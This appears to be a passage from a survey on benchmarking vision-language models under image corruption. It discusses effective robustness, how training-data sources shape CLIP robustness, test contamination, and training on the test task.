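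Suppose $w=1$ and $b=-0.7$. The line predicts 66.5% accuracy on altered data for a model with 80% ordinary accuracy, and 81.7% for a model with 90%. If the two models score 70% and 80% on the altered data, both have lost 10 points, but their effective robustness is +3.5 and −1.7 points.

How robust a model looks depends on which test set counts as ordinary. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned Flickr photographs, using ImageNet-V2 as the altered set. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet accuracy was used to predict accuracy on the altered set, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the prediction used accuracy on held-out YFCC images. A model tends to score lower on ordinary images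 from a source it did not train on, which lowers its predicted score on the altered set, so the model beats the prediction.

Their remedy is to predict from both ordinary accuracies, $x$ and $y$, at once:

$$\beta(x,y)=\operatorname{expit}\big(w_x\operatorname{logit}(x)+w_y\operatorname{logit}(y)+b\big).$$

To fit it, they also trained models on mixtures of the two sources and repeated the comparison with LAION instead of YFCC. The table shows effective robustness in points, averaged over four altered sets: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

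| Comparison | Models | Predicted from ImageNet accuracy only | Predicted from both accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | 36 trained on ImageNet | −1.6 | 0.1 |
| | 13 trained on YFCC | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet and LAION | 37 trained on ImageNet | −5.1 | 0.0 |
| | 14 trained on LAION | 6.0 | 0.0 |

For ImageNet-R in the LAION comparison, adding the predictor raised the share of variance explained from 22% to 98%, far more than the slight improvement that comes from adding any predictor.

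Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP models trained on web data have no real advantage in effective robustness. This is true of the adjusted score, but the adjustment can remove a benefit that users would notice. If varied training images help a model recognize drawings, they also raise its accuracy on held-out images from the same varied source, and the adjustment subtracts the gain. A model with zero effective robustness is as accurate on drawings as its accuracy on familiar data predicts, but it may still recognize drawings better than other models do.

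The method is hard to apply to a corruption campaign for VLMs because it requires knowing what each model was trained on and having many baseline models with widely varying accuracy. A line fitted to the nine main models in VLM-RobustBench would mostly reflect differences among their four model families. Shi and colleagues also note that the straight-line relation fails for some corruptions.

### Experiments that change only the data

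CLIP lost about 6 points on ImageNet-V2, while most ImageNet classifiers lost 12. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible reasons for the difference: the number of training images, their source, learning from captions, the prompts used in testing, and CLIP's contrastive training method, which pulls matching images and captions together.

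To isolate the effect of captions, "Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. It then trained one network on the images with their captions and another on the same images with category labels. For both networks, accuracy on altered images had the same linear relationship to accuracy on ordinary images, and neither network was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP.

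They also tried the reverse, keeping CLIP's kind of data and removing most of the language. They trained a network on the YFCC images alone, then taught it categories using labels found by searching the captions for category names. The search labelled only 11% of the images. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the altered sets, while CLIP trained on the full YFCC set scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Both therefore kept about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy on the altered sets. Different prompts and other contrastive methods did not explain CLIP's robustness, and earlier work had already ruled out the number of images, so the source of the images was the remaining explanation.

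*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, by Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), examines which property of the source matters. They labelled thousands of images by hand as natural images or renditions, such as sketches and paintings, and trained classifiers to sort the rest of LAION. They then trained CLIP from scratch on sets of about 57 million images with different proportions of renditions. The table shows percent accuracy on test sets from which they removed images of the wrong type.

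| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| random LAION sample | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images hardly changed. Only an estimated 8% to 14% of the random sample were renditions, though many of its images were ambiguous. Training on it worked nearly as well as training on the first mixture, which was 23% renditions, so a modest share of a style in the training data can be enough.

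Removing copies of the test images does not solve this problem. An earlier project deleted LAION images that closely resembled the test sets, and a CLIP model trained on the rest still did well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining 187 million images were renditions.

The source of the training data also affects which weaknesses a model has. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 83 CLIP models with 127 ImageNet classifiers. CLIP models trained on LAION were more robust to unusual shapes, while those trained on OpenAI's private collection were more robust to unusual poses and backgrounds. The LAION models followed the same trend whether they were trained on 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion images.

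These CLIP experiments support the argument behind LAION-C only by analogy, because they varied photographs and drawings and did not test blur or noise. A direct test would sort web images by blur, train two CLIP encoders on equal numbers of images, one with blurred images included and one without, and build otherwise identical VLMs on them. The two training sets would need similar subjects, since blurred photographs show more night scenes and moving objects than sharp ones.

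### Questions already in the training data

If the benchmark's questions and answers were in the training data, memorized answers raise clean accuracy but can either shrink or enlarge the drop under corruption. Suppose a model would normally score 70% on clean images, 60% on corrupted ones and 40% without images, but has memorized the answers to a random fifth of the questions. Its clean accuracy rises to 76%. If the question's wording is enough for the model to recall the answer, its accuracy also rises to 68% on corrupted images and 52% without images, so the drop shrinks from 10 points to 8. If the model recalls the answer only when it sees the intact image, those two scores stay at 60% and 40%, and the drop grows to 16 points.

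| | Clean | Corrupted | No image | Drop | Drop divided by visual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing memorized | 70 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 33% |
| Wording triggers the memory | 76 | 68 | 52 | 8 | 33% |
| Intact image triggers the memory | 76 | 60 | 40 | 16 | 44% |

So the same leak can make a model look more robust or much less robust. Memorized wording doesn't change the relative corruption error, shown in the last column, because it shrinks the drop and the visual gain in the same proportion. This is another reason to run the test without images, although it doesn't protect against memorized pictures.

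New versions of the questions can reveal memorization. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) alters the image so that the original question has a different correct answer but is about as hard or easier. A model that has memorized the original will probably fail on the new version, and the tester does not need to know what leaked. In the bus example, the new picture might show number 71 instead of 17, moving the correct answer from C to D. Rewording the question alone would miss a model that recognizes the photograph.

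Evaluators can test each model on the original and new questions, with both clean and corrupted images. If the accuracy lost to corruption differs between the two sets of questions much more for one model than for the others, memorization is a likely cause. A lower score on the new questions does not prove memorization by itself, since most classifiers also lost accuracy on the new photographs in ImageNet-V2.

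### Models trained for this kind of test

Robust-R1, by Tang and colleagues, shows how hard it can be to interpret the benchmark score of a model trained on damaged images. They applied 16 types of degradation to the images in 10,000 training questions and trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to describe the damage before answering. The types include darkness and motion blur, which closely resemble the poor lighting and camera shake in R-Bench. The model's overall R-Bench score rose from 0.485 to 0.502.

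They also corrupted the images in three other question sets at several strengths and report a much smaller drop in accuracy than for all other models, but their own scores contradict this. The table gives percent accuracy on clean images and at full corruption strength.

| Question set | Original model: clean, damaged | Drop | Robust-R1: clean, damaged | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMB | 80.6, 74.5 | 6.1 | 81.4, 75.4 | 6.1 |
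| MMStar | 54.7, 48.7 | 6.1 | 56.9, 49.5 | 7.3 |
| RealWorldQA | 65.2, 60.7 | 4.6 | 67.7, 63.3 | 4.5 |

Robust-R1 does better on corrupted images mainly because it does better on images in general. Gemma3-4B, which did not have Robust-R1's training, loses only 1.9 to 2.6 points on the same sets, though it starts from lower scores on clean images.

When Tang and colleagues trained the model on the degraded images without the reasoning, its R-Bench score fell to 0.447, below the original model's. Training a version with the same kind of reasoning on clean images would show whether the degraded images contribute anything. Leaving one type of degradation out of training and testing on it would show whether the benefit carries over to types the model wasn't trained on.

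Training on the exact test distortions can have a much larger effect, as Li and colleagues found when they fine-tuned a classifier for LAION-C. Its accuracy on undistorted images fell only slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%, so a clean score would not have revealed the extra training.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish training on a benchmark's questions from training on its type of task, such as answering multiple-choice questions. They regard training on the task as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but it still distorts comparisons.

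Researchers tested 56 language models. For the same amount of training computation, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K, and the newer models' lead disappeared. Models moved by an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking and 7.7 in the GSM8K ranking.

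Equal fine-tuning might simply erase real differences, so the researchers tested it on a difference they had created. They took the older models that had used at least as much training computation as the smallest newer model, and trained copies of them on the task data. The copies gained a lead similar to that of the newer models, and equal fine-tuning then removed that lead.

The newer models' lead depended heavily on the question format. On two other benchmarks, they led when the questions listed lettered options, but not when the same questions were scored by which answer text a model assigned the highest probability. Memorized questions are a poor explanation for this difference, since both formats used the same questions.

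Most of the VLM campaigns here use lettered options, so practice with that format may raise clean accuracy in the same way. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) recommends that benchmarks prepare all models equally by default. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) adapts the idea to benchmarks with no training set. It prepares each model on one example and then on the test questions, and reports similarly consistent rankings.

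Researchers can prepare models equally for a corruption benchmark in two ways. Fine-tuning every model on the same clean questions evens out their practice with the format. Adding the same corrupted images also evens out their exposure to the corruptions, but the benchmark then measures how well each model learns to handle corruption. That may be of little use to someone who will run the released model unchanged. Neither method works for a closed model unless its provider offers fine-tuning.

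### When the training data are secret

Most developers do not publish their training images, so outsiders can rarely establish how much of a score comes from exposure to the corruptions during training. Benchmark organizers can still test for it with corruptions that they keep private. For each published corruption, they prepare a private one from the same category and match the two for human accuracy. Suppose model X loses 4 points on the published corruptions and 11 on the private ones, while model Y loses 7 and 9. X's extra loss of 7 points, against Y's 2, suggests that X's training fits the published list better. X may also just be weak on a particular private corruption, so the test needs several in each category.

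Testing a hosted model on private corruptions exposes the images to its provider, so organizers should retire a set after using it this way. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on LAION-C except for analysis, but its code is public, and nobody can check whether a closed model's developer has complied.

Campaigns can also ask developers to fill in a short disclosure form, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer:

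- the sources of the training images and the date of the newest ones
- any corruptions added during training, with their strengths
- any benchmark training sets used, including those of related benchmarks
- whether benchmark scores or examples guided the choice of training data
- the method and result of any search for test questions in the training data

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), which concerns AI agents that work in a computer terminal, is a good example to follow for the last item. It checks all 1,535 of its training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning, and lists which text it compared. A VLM developer would also have to search for the images, including altered copies.

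A search for copied benchmark questions would probably miss training data chosen to suit a benchmark. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) scores 10 million web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, then trains a classifier to pick similar documents from the whole collection. Even the best matches are only moderately similar to the examples. The question about how developers chose their data covers this kind of selection.

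Without information about the models' training data, conclusions should be limited to the released systems. If one model loses 5 points under blur and another loses 9, a buyer can use that result whatever the cause. But the result isn't enough to attribute the difference to a better architecture, or to predict that the first model will also lose less under a corruption outside the test.
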